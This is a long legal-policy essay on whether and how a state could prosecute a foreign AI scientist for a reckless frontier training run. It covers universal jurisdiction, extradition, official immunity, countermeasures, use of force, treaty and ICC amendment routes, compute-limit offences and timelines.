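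Whether to charge her would then be partly a political decision. Britain, for example, allows prosecutions for torture abroad only if the Attorney General, a government minister, consents. Ministers in State C would be thinking about what happened to Canada. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, as she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States wanted her for fraud. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them for more than a thousand days. It released them in September 2021, just after Meng reached a deal with American prosecutors and left for home. China denied that the cases were connected. Canada had at least acted under a treaty, at the request of a powerful ally, whereas State C would be acting alone.

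### Evidence and extradition

State C would also want to prosecute her colleagues, starting with the chief executive who approved the training run. It would have to ask State A to extradite him, and extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. The two offences need not have the same name. In Meng's case, the Canadian judge decided that the conduct amounted to fraud in Canada, although Canada did not have the American sanctions behind the charge. State A, however, has no offence that resembles State C's.

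If State A passed such a law next year, it might not help. Smith treats the arrest of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, as the landmark case on universal jurisdiction. British police arrested him in London in October 1998 on a Spanish warrant. In 1999 the House of Lords ruled that Britain could extradite him only for torture committed after torture abroad became a crime under British law in 1988, which removed most of the charges. The government sent him home the next year on health grounds. A court that followed the same reasoning would refuse to extradite the chief executive for work he approved before State A changed its law. Many states also refuse to extradite their own citizens.

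Documents are a little easier to obtain than people, because some legal assistance treaties drop the dual criminality rule for simple requests. But these treaties often keep the rule for searches and seizures, which State C would need, and they usually contain a security exception like the one in the nuclear terrorism convention. An engineer abroad who volunteered to testify might face prosecution at home for disclosing trade secrets.

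### The company

State C might prefer to charge the company, which made the decision and has the money. Countries differ on whether a company can be convicted of a crime. American courts can convict a company for almost any crime an employee commits on the job if the employee meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but it can fine them for their managers' wrongdoing. Even if State C's law allowed the charge, a company with no office there cannot be "present" in the way a tourist can, so the statute would have to allow a trial in its absence.

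A conviction would lead to a fine that State C could not collect abroad. Chief Justice Marshall stated the usual rule in *The Antelope*: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." State C could seize the company's assets in State C, such as money that local customers owed it, and could ban the product. A ban would rest on ordinary territorial jurisdiction and might cost the company more than the fine.

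Swedish prosecutors have charged two former executives of the oil company Lundin with complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. One of them, Alex Schneiter, is Swiss and did not live in Sweden, but in 2022 Sweden's Supreme Court let the case against him go ahead, finding that he had a sufficient connection with the country. The prosecutors also asked for a corporate fine and the confiscation of profits. The case shows that a business executive can be tried under universal jurisdiction for decisions made in an office. But the charge was a recognised war crime, and the company was Swedish.

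### Proving that the risk was unjustified

A copy of the document on the scientist's laptop would largely establish what she knew. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the risk existed, but the model is on servers in State B. State C's experts could test only the version on sale, which may have safeguards that the original lacked. Its behaviour would also be weak evidence of what anyone could have known before training.

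The trial would then depend on forecasts. If five experts put the chance of losing control at 20 percent and five put it at 0.1 percent, the average would be about 10 percent. That would match the figure in the company's document, but none of the ten experts would believe it. The court would have trouble rejecting the 0.1 percent estimate unless the prosecutor could show that the experts who gave it had made a mistake.

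Italian courts disagreed even in an easier case, where there were victims and seismologists had studied the hazard for a century. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given to people in L'Aquila shortly before the 2009 earthquake, which killed more than 300. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014.

State C would do best to rely less on forecasts. If the company had published a safety policy that promised to stop training when a model passed a certain test, but kept training after one did, the prosecutor could argue that the risk was unjustified by the company's own standards. Internal warnings that managers overruled would help for the same reason. The defence would reply that the policy was voluntary, that State A's regulators had not objected and that the model might have cured diseases.

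The defence could also argue that the scientist can't have a fair trial, because test results that might clear her are in State B too and she can't force the company to release them. A judge might well agree and stop the case. So even with a law written for the purpose and the suspect in custody, State C would probably not get a conviction that survived an appeal.

### If the project belongs to a government

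Now suppose that State A's government runs the project. International law protects foreign officials from other states' courts in two ways. Personal immunity covers everything that a few very senior officials do, including their private acts, but only while they hold office. The *Arrest Warrant* judgment applied it to a serving foreign minister. Functional immunity covers only official acts, but it extends to junior officials and lasts after they leave office, because those acts count as the state's own.

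| Person who visits State C | Protection from its criminal courts |
|---|---|
| State A's serving president | Complete |
| A former president who approved the project | For official acts, unless an exception applies |
| A scientist at a government laboratory | For official acts, unless an exception applies |
| A scientist at a private contractor | Uncertain; depends on whether she was exercising state functions |
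| A scientist at an ordinary company | None |

Functional immunity is a strong defence even when people have died. In 2012 two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker shot dead two Indian fishermen whom they apparently took for pirates. India wanted to try them, but in 2020 an arbitral tribunal ruled that they were immune because they had acted as Italian officials, though Italy had to pay compensation.

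Lawyers more readily accept exceptions to functional immunity for the gravest international crimes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2021 that an Afghan army lieutenant could not claim this immunity for war crimes. The International Law Commission's 2022 draft lists six crimes to which it does not apply: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. Even that list is controversial, and eight members of the Commission voted against it in 2017. Reckless AI development is not on the list, so a scientist at State A's defence ministry would probably go free as soon as State A claimed immunity for her.

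### How powerful states have responded

Belgium had one of the world's broadest universal jurisdiction laws. Passed in 1993 and extended in 1999 to genocide and crimes against humanity, it allowed victims to start cases with no link to Belgium. In 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans over the 1994 genocide, and the law stayed in place. Complaints followed against Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister, and in 2003 against former President George H. W. Bush and General Tommy Franks, who had commanded the invasion of Iraq. That June Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, said the United States would oppose further spending on NATO's new headquarters in Brussels until the matter was settled. Belgium replaced the law in August. Unless a treaty requires otherwise, a case now generally needs a suspect who is Belgian or lives in Belgium, or a victim who was Belgian or had lived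 there for three years.

Spain narrowed its universal jurisdiction law in two stages. In 2005 its Constitutional Court ruled that a case about genocide in Guatemala needed no link to Spain, and Spanish judges then examined complaints against Israeli, American and Chinese officials. In 2009 parliament required a Spanish victim, a suspect in Spain or some other relevant link. The case against Chinese officials over Tibet continued because one complainant had become a Spanish citizen. After the judges ordered the arrest of former Chinese president Jiang Zemin, China protested, and parliament tightened the law again in 2014. For genocide and similar crimes, the suspect now has to be Spanish, live in Spain, or be in Spain after the government has refused extradition. The Constitutional Court upheld the change in 2018.

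Both countries kept the power to try foreigners who settle there, and other states have since extended their laws to suspects who are merely present. Smith notes that the United States did this for war crimes in 2023 and Denmark for several crimes in 2024. The choice of defendants brought down the broader laws. A leading AI scientist holds no office, but her government might value her as much as China valued Meng.

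The United States has gone much further against the International Criminal Court. Under an executive order of February 2025, it sanctioned individual prosecutors and judges, adding two more officials in August 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026). When it sanctioned the whole institution in October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The Treasury still allowed some transactions, including those for telecommunications, software and pensions (Outlook India, *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC*, 2026). The full measures take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals who provide services to the Court (van den Berg, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026).

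These sanctions also affect institutions outside the United States. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that a foreign bank may obey them because it could otherwise lose access to the American banking system. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that the Court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid part of its 2026 salaries in advance. One project that provides medical care to victims is more than a year late because a partner organisation pulled out. Three of the judges are suing the American government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

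The Court's 125 members have not agreed on a response. Human Rights Watch counts seven countries that decided to leave within a year, though it does not attribute every decision to American pressure. In November van den Berg found that diplomats did not expect an early deal on reforms, although several said privately that members could clarify the Court's power over serving leaders of non-member states.

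State C should expect at least as much hostility, because it would claim power over an American without even the territorial link on which the Court relies. It also could not count on China's support. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders called state consent and officials' immunities "of paramount importance" in a declaration quoted in JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin* points out that the declaration changes no law, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. But the governments of the two countries with most of the leading AI developers have now endorsed that position.

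### Warrants without arrests

Supporters of universal jurisdiction reply that a warrant can be useful even if nobody carries it out, because the suspect can no longer travel freely. There is some evidence for this. Smith notes that when Vladimir Putin travelled to meet Trump in 2025, he avoided countries likely to arrest him on the International Criminal Court's warrant over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In December 2009 a London court issued a warrant for Tzipi Livni, Israel's former foreign minister, and withdrew it on learning that she was not in Britain. Other Israeli politicians called off visits for fear of similar warrants.

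Both examples have a less encouraging side. In 2011 Britain changed its law to require the chief prosecutor's consent before private complainants could obtain such warrants. Human Rights Watch reports that Tajikistan, a member of the Court, twice let Putin visit without arresting him and then gave notice that it was leaving. The warrant for Putin also did not end the war in Ukraine.

A warrant from State C would restrict the scientist less than the Court's warrant restricts Putin, because no other country would have a duty to act on it. State C could ask Interpol to circulate a notice, but Interpol's constitution bars it from political and military matters, and State A would insist that the case was political. AI researchers are easier to deter than presidents, though, because they go to conferences abroad, change employers and can find well-paid work that carries no risk of arrest. If only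 one small country had such a law, researchers would mostly just avoid going there. If a dozen popular destinations had it, some researchers would probably reconsider their work.

### Suing the other government

State C could complain about State A or State B instead of pursuing the scientist. It would normally have to show that it had been injured, unless the duty was owed to every state (an obligation *erga omnes*). The International Court of Justice introduced this idea in 1970 and gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples.

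The most successful use of it began in November 2019, when The Gambia sued Myanmar over the army's massacres of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia was the first state with no direct connection to the alleged crimes to bring a case under the Genocide Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). In 2022 the judges ruled that The Gambia did not have to be directly affected, as they had ruled for Belgium in its case against Senegal. On 19 November 2026 they found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first such finding against any state. They also let The Gambia claim reparations on behalf of the Rohingya.

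The ruling helps State C by allowing an unconnected state to enforce a duty that protects everyone, but the case took seven years and concerned harm that had already happened. The Court can order emergency measures sooner, and did so within about ten weeks in this case, but Myanmar failed to preserve evidence as the order required, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The judgment binds only the two governments, as Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* notes, and it does not convict any individual.

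State C's main difficulty is that no treaty both forbids reckless AI development and sends disputes about it to the Court. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because Myanmar had joined a treaty that did both for genocide. The Court held in 1995, in a case about East Timor, that a state must consent to be sued even if the duty at issue is *erga omnes*. State C would have to find a rule that State A was already breaking and a court with the power to rule on the breach.

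### Must states already regulate the risk?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the rule exists. They start with the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They note that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety use similar ideas, and conclude that the principle is now a general one covering any grave and uncertain threat. They think it covers AI because many experts are alarmed and a mistake might be impossible to correct.

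The paper's next argument rests on the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. In 2022 it considered a complaint against Australia about rising seas that might threaten lives ten to fifteen years later. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to license and supervise dangerous activities. On this reasoning, State B already has to regulate the scientist's company. It would also have to investigate and prosecute those responsible for any AI attack that fell short of extinction. The company has no duty of its own under human rights law, which binds states.

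The weakest step is the claim that the precautionary principle applies outside environmental and health law. Druzin and colleagues cite authorities against this claim in their footnotes. The scholar Arie Trouwborst holds that the principle in general international law is limited to the environment. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the principle still awaited an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. The International Court of Justice has declined to hold that the principle reverses the burden of proof. Many lawyers read it as permitting governments to regulate, not requiring them to.

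The right to life may be a stronger basis for the argument on its own, but the European cases are less similar than they look. The leading one concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul where a methane explosion killed people living nearby, after experts had warned of that danger. No comparable record exists for loss of control of AI. State C's citizens also live outside State B, and in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young Portuguese people sue 32 other countries over climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a broader view of states' responsibility for harm that crosses borders. On a cautious reading, State B must at least assess the danger and supervise the work, which falls well short of a duty to ban it.

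If the argument is right, it gives State C grounds to complain to State B, but no right to try the scientist. State C could test the argument by asking the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu led a campaign for such an opinion on climate change, and in July 2025 the Court advised that states' duties to protect the climate system are owed *erga omnes*. An advisory opinion is not binding, but requesting one requires only a majority in the Assembly, not State A's consent.

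The weaker reading of the principle would also help State C defend a ban on the company's products if another government complained under trade law. State C can also refuse visas to the company's staff or recall its ambassador. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and a state may take them even if no one has broken international law.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a treaty or freezing a government's assets, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. The state must first demand that the breach end, and the countermeasure must be proportionate and must not involve force. An injured state may take countermeasures, but it is disputed whether an uninjured state may do so to defend an obligation *erga omnes*. The International Law Commission left the question open in its 2001 articles on state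 responsibility.

Supporters of countermeasures by uninjured states cite examples such as the freezing of about 300 billion dollars of Russian central bank reserves after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, much of it by states that Russia had not attacked. Opponents answer that this lets rich countries appoint themselves as police, since few other countries hold assets they could freeze. The same disagreement arises over cyberattacks. In 2019 Estonia's president argued that uninjured states could join in countermeasures against a cyberattack, and France's defence ministry rejected the idea the same year.

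The dispute could matter to State C if it wanted to hack into the data centre and interrupt the training run. State C would first have to show a breach by State B, and a company's risky project does not automatically put the state in breach. If State C misjudged the law, it would be the wrongdoer. An AI treaty would put State C in a much better position. Under the Commission's articles, a state counts as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, as a secret weapons programme does under a disarmament agreement. A breach of an AI treaty could meet that test, in which case State C would not need the disputed rule.

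Without a breach, State C might plead necessity, which can excuse an illegal act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". Hungary used this plea to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice required a peril that was established at the time, not merely possible. Extinction is grave, but a 10 percent chance of it would probably not meet that standard.

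### Force

Necessity can never excuse the use of force, so a missile strike on the data centre would need a different justification. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council has wide discretion to call a training run a threat to international peace, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution.

Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and neither State B nor the company intends one. Some governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, while others read Article 51 literally and reject this. The classic statement of when a state may strike first followed an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state,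 later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

State C would need a still broader claim, because it would be acting against a danger that might never arrive. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying it would otherwise face an Iraqi bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The United States defended a wider doctrine of pre-emption in 2002, and in June 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Both governments claimed self-defence, and many others called the strikes unlawful. Supporters of pre-emption argue that the old test makes no sense when waiting would be fatal, which is also the argument for the "Protective Actions" in the draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This argument is strongest for superintelligence, since a state that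 waited for proof might lose the ability to respond. But the 10 percent figure comes from a private document, and a government that could bomb on that basis could bomb any laboratory whose work it feared. In 2004, a panel of senior figures advising the UN Secretary-General accepted first strikes only against imminent attacks. It said a state should take evidence of more distant dangers to the Security Council.

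## How could such a crime be created, and how long would it take?

State C has few good ways to stop a foreign training run today, so it might campaign for a new crime that would at least apply to the next scientist. Governments could create one by treaty, by amending the Rome Statute, through the UN Security Council, or by passing national laws until the offence became part of customary international law.

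| Route | Approval needed | Likely holdouts | Could State C then try a foreign developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | An agreed text, then ratification state by state | United States, China, Russia | Yes, if the treaty has an extradite-or-prosecute clause |
| Rome Statute amendment | 84 of 125 members, then ratification state by state | Members with AI companies; the United States and China are outside | Not through the amendment alone |
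| Security Council resolution | 9 of 15 votes and no veto | Any permanent member | Only if the resolution said so |
| National laws that become custom | No vote, but wide practice and little protest | States whose scientists would face arrest | Yes, once the custom existed |

### A new treaty

Governments could first ask the UN General Assembly to call a treaty conference, or a group of willing states could negotiate alone. The conference would adopt a text, normally by two-thirds of the states voting, and each government would then decide whether to ratify it. The extradite-or-prosecute clause could follow the nuclear terrorism convention almost word for word.

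States that want a treaty can make one quickly if they don't wait for reluctant states. In December 2016 the General Assembly called for negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, and 122 states adopted a treaty the following July. It came into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty made this way could be ready within a few years. Its members would then have a duty to arrest visiting American and Chinese scientists suspected of the crime, even though their governments had rejected the treaty. Treaty jurisdiction is most open to challenge in such cases.

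The alternative is to wait for the two leading AI powers to lead a coalition, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that this coalition could attract nearly every other state, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

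### The fight over the crimes against humanity convention

Negotiations for a convention on crimes against humanity show how hard it is to agree on such a clause, even for recognised atrocities. According to Wetzel's *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (2026), academics started the project in 2008, and the International Law Commission took it up in 2014. The Commission finished its draft articles in 2019 and recommended a convention, but the General Assembly only took note of them and did not agree to formal negotiations until December 2024.

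A preparatory committee first met from 19 to 30 January 2026. Xinhua's *Preparatory Committee For UN Conference On Crimes Against Humanity Opens 1st Session* reported that opposition from Russia and others kept the committee from choosing all its officers on the opening day. The committee meets again in April 2027, and the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group, says the conference will be held in 2028 and 2029.

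One of the main disputes is over the jurisdiction clause. Draft article 7(2) requires a party to give its courts jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory whom it does not extradite. Schuetze and Wetzel (2026), two Amnesty International staff, describe the changes that Asian governments want in *Symposium on Prosecuting Asia-Pacific Crimes*. China wants to delete the paragraph, so that jurisdiction would depend on links such as territory and nationality. It also wants to remove a reference to "the duty of every State" to prosecute, although the preamble to the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* (2024) already contains similar words. Singapore wants to limit the paragraph to nationals of states that join the convention. Türkiye wants the same limit, and would give priority to the states of territory and nationality. India also asked for national jurisdiction to come first,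 according to ETV Bharat's *Terrorist Acts Meeting Threshold Should Be Treated As Crimes Against Humanity* (2026).

If an AI treaty followed Singapore's proposal, State C could not try the scientist unless State A had joined. Under Türkiye's priority rule, State A or State B could claim priority to try her, and she might go home to a government that approved of her work.

Schuetze and Wetzel reply that international law does not rank the grounds of jurisdiction. A priority rule would make the arresting state ask permission, wait indefinitely for an answer, or hand the suspect over with no guarantee of a trial. They also cite Amnesty's argument that a suspect who can travel freely is probably not under serious investigation at home. This argument is persuasive for a torturer whose government protects him, but less so for the scientist, since State B may have examined the company's work and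 found it lawful.

### Amending the Rome Statute

Any member of the International Criminal Court may propose a new crime by sending a text to the UN Secretary-General. At least three months later, the members' assembly decides by simple majority whether to take it up. If the members cannot reach consensus, Article 121, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, requires two-thirds of all members, not only those present, to vote for it. That is currently 84 of 125. Seven members have begun to leave, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026), and once they have gone the requirement will be 79 of 118.

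Most amendments bind every member once seven-eighths have ratified them, which means 110 states now and 104 after the departures. Allowing the Court to try companies would require this kind of amendment, because Article 25 limits it to human beings. A new crime, however, takes effect a year after ratification, and only for the members that ratify it. The Court may not try the crime if the suspect is a national of a member that has refused it, or if the conduct happened there. This rule prevents a majority from later exposing a member's citizens to crimes their government never accepted. If State A had refused the new crime, the Court could not try the scientist for it, even if State B had accepted it.

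The United States and China have never joined the Court, and Article 121 does not mention citizens of non-members. Under its ordinary rules, the Court could try an American for work done in a country that had accepted the crime. But in 2010, when members extended a ban on certain weapons to civil wars, they recorded their understanding that non-members would have the same protection as members that did not accept the change. They also excluded non-members' nationals from the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, unless the Security Council refers the case. Members would probably do the same for AI, given the American campaign against the Court, and the United States and China could veto any referral.

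ICC members seldom add crimes that powerful states dislike. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Working Group on Amendments* lists Mexico's October 2009 proposal to make it a war crime to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Members have never adopted it. Vanuatu's ecocide proposal is also pending.

The crime of aggression got further. Governments listed it in the Statute on 17 July 1998 but could not agree on a definition until 2010. The Court received jurisdiction over it on 17 July 2018, twenty years after it was listed. GIPA, which campaigns for prosecutions of aggression, counts about 45 ratifications of the 2010 amendments on aggression. In July 2025 members held a special session on bringing the rules for aggression closer to those for other crimes, but did not adopt the change. The Court has not yet tried anyone for aggression. Reckless AI development would start from further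 back, because by 1998 governments had already punished aggression at Nuremberg and agreed on a General Assembly definition of it in 1974.

### A Security Council resolution

The Security Council can impose a duty on every state at once. Nine of its fifteen members must vote for the resolution, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which required all states to pass and enforce laws barring private actors from making or acquiring such weapons.

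A UN Security Council resolution similar to Resolution 1540 (2004) could order every state to ban unlicensed training runs above a certain size and to extradite or prosecute anyone who broke the ban. Resolution 1540 doesn't require universal jurisdiction, so the new resolution would have to go further. Some governments complained even in 2004 that fifteen states were legislating for the whole world. Many states were also slow to pass the required laws, and the committee that monitors compliance has a mandate until 2032.

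Copying the resolution's definitions might also exempt the scientist's company. The resolution covers "non-State actors", meaning people and organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and a lawyer could argue that State B's permission puts the company outside that definition. The wording helped the nuclear powers to support the resolution, because it did not restrict their own programmes. The United States and China might, for the same reason, accept an AI resolution that stopped everybody except the companies they had licensed, but the smaller states that had to enforce it would have reason to resent the exemption.

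### National laws that become custom

State C could also begin alone by passing a statute and hoping that other states copy it. The International Court of Justice held in its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment that a custom can form in a short time if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including the practice of states whose interests are specially affected. For AI, those are above all the United States and China, so even fifty statutes from countries with no AI industry would be weak evidence of a custom.

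A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is not bound by it, so State A could preserve its position by protesting every time. Protests can also have practical effects. In 1996 the United States passed the Helms-Burton Act, which penalised foreign companies for dealing in property that Cuba had confiscated from Americans. The European Union responded with a regulation forbidding European companies to comply.

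National laws may have a better chance of leading to a treaty. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes, so the American government pressed other industrial countries to adopt the same rule, and they signed a convention in 1997. A country with leading AI companies could likewise start by regulating its own citizens' work at home and abroad. Other governments would have little ground for protest, and the country's companies would have a reason to want foreign competitors under the same law.

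### How long would it take?

Governments have taken anywhere from a few months to two decades to create comparable rules.

| Rule | Work began | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague hijacking convention | 1968 | 1970 | 1971 |
| Convention against Torture | 1977 | 1984 | 1987 |
| Terrorist bombings convention | 1996 | 1997 | 2001 |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | 1997 | 2005 | 2007 |
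| Aggression in the Rome Statute | 1998 | 2010 | 2018 |
| Resolution 1540 | 2003 | 2004 | 2004 |
| Crimes against humanity convention | 2014 | 2029 if on schedule | Unknown |

Few governments were willing to defend hijackers and bombers, and states agreed quickly on what they wanted to stop. Aggression took longer, partly because the governments negotiating the crime could imagine their own leaders on trial. Reckless AI development resembles aggression in this respect, because the states with the most advanced companies would have to agree to expose their own engineers to prosecution.

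If work began in early 2027 and moved as fast as it did on the terrorist bombings convention, the crime would exist in 2032. At the pace of the torture convention, it would take until 2037, and at the pace of the crime of aggression, until 2047.

Some forecasts of AI progress leave less time than any of these. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, though a company has commercial reasons to promise quick results. Other forecasters expect slower progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before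 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey's demanding definition required AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These dates are for different milestones, and none is a forecast of when control would be lost. They still affect the choice of route. On the faster forecasts, only a Security Council resolution or an emergency treaty would be ready in time. On the slower ones, a treaty that moved as fast as the torture convention would come into force about a decade before the milestone, while a crime that moved as slowly as aggression would not be ready until the year of the superforecasters' median forecast.

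A disaster could speed up the process. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had agreed on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. It came into force in October. But that convention only obliged governments to share information, which is much easier for them to accept than having their citizens arrested abroad. Waiting for a similar disaster is also a poor plan for AI, because the first serious accident might be irreversible.

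### Punishing a broken limit or a reckless risk

Whichever route they took, governments would have to decide whether to punish people for breaking a measurable limit or for creating the danger itself. This choice would affect how easily prosecutors could prove the crime, how long the law would stay useful, and whether foreign courts would have a good reason to enforce it.

Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10^24 computing operations, as Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty does, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Inspectors could check compliance because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A court would need only records of the chips and how long they ran. Two countries that adopted the same limit would also satisfy the dual criminality rule for extradition.

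But a numerical limit quickly becomes outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that two published models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, already used four to five times the upper limit they propose. The limit would soon be obsolete if every party had to ratify an amendment to change it.

International drug law offers a model for updating the limits in an AI treaty. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a UN commission can add a drug to the controlled list by a two-thirds vote, and the change normally binds the parties 180 days after they receive notice. The 1988 trafficking convention then requires its parties to make trafficking in the listed drugs a crime. An AI treaty could let a technical body lower a computing limit in the same way, with a notice period long enough for developers to know the law before they act.

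An offence of recklessly risking catastrophe would not become outdated in this way. It would also cover a company that found a dangerous method needing very little computing. It is defined by the wrong itself, which gives State C a better reason to try a foreigner than the breach of a computing limit does. But judges in different countries could hear the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk was substantial, so a scientist could not know in advance where she was safe from prosecution.

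Governments could combine the two. The Geneva Conventions already work this way, since states must suppress every violation but need to try or hand over suspects only for grave breaches. An AI treaty could leave ordinary breaches of the limit to the state where they happened, and apply the extradite-or-prosecute duty only to someone who deliberately broke the limit while aware of a substantial risk of catastrophe.

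In the scientist's case, computing records would prove the first part, and the document with the 10 percent figure would be strong evidence of the second. The treaty could specify that runs above the limit are dangerous, so that judges would not have to choose between rival forecasts. This seems to be the best available design, although a reckless developer who stayed just below the limit would not be covered.

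### Would universal jurisdiction be a good idea?

Supporters can argue that a ban enforced in only some countries would move the work to the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Universal jurisdiction would make it riskier for engineers to move, but it would do less to stop a permissive country that had enough engineers of its own.

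The threat of prison might also deter individuals in a way that a company fine does not. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity does, so a treaty with a hundred members would deter researchers far better than State C's law alone.

Sceptics argue that people who think a rival will build the system anyway are hard to deter. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race similarly. This is a good objection to one country's criminal law but a weaker one to a treaty, because under a treaty the rival could face prosecution too.

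Abuse is a more serious worry. A government could arrest a competitor's chief scientist on a pretext and question her about trade secrets, or hold her as a bargaining chip. The safeguards that Higgins and colleagues wanted would help, such as having an independent prosecutor and offering the case first to the suspect's own state. A deadline would improve the second safeguard. If State A had not opened a genuine investigation within six months, State C could proceed. That would answer much of Schuetze and Wetzel's complaint about priority rules. But no treaty can make a country's judges independent, and a widely ratified one would include countries whose judges do what the government wants.

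A vague offence might also deter safety researchers, some of whom deliberately train models to deceive or disobey so that they can study how it happens. Careful researchers would probably be the first to give up such work if they feared arrest abroad, leaving it to people who worry less about the law. A measurable limit would reduce this problem, since many of these experiments use small models, and a licence could cover the rest.

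The campaign against the International Criminal Court shows that sharing the work among many states doesn't fully protect them from retaliation. Quell (2026) reported in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, published that September, that Chad had cited American pressure when it decided to withdraw. In a phone call in July, an American official had asked it to reconsider its membership. A powerful government can press the members one at a time. Small states are the easiest to press, and they would often be the ones that found a visiting scientist on their territory.

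Prosecutions could also damage the cooperation that any limit on AI depends on. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would rely partly on interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers to verify compliance. Engineers who feared their answers might lead to a foreign arrest warrant would say less, and their governments might stop them from travelling. The treaty could bar prosecutors from using what researchers told inspectors, and could protect whistleblowers from prosecution. Neither protection would do much to restrain a government that had stayed out of the treaty.

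Most of these burdens fall on a state that acts alone or with a few small allies, and it would gain little deterrence. A treaty that included the United States and China would be safer, because neither could easily object to a rule it had accepted. Those two countries could also prosecute most leading developers themselves, so universal jurisdiction would be needed mainly for engineers who moved their work to a country outside the treaty, or whose own government had quietly decided not to enforce the treaty.
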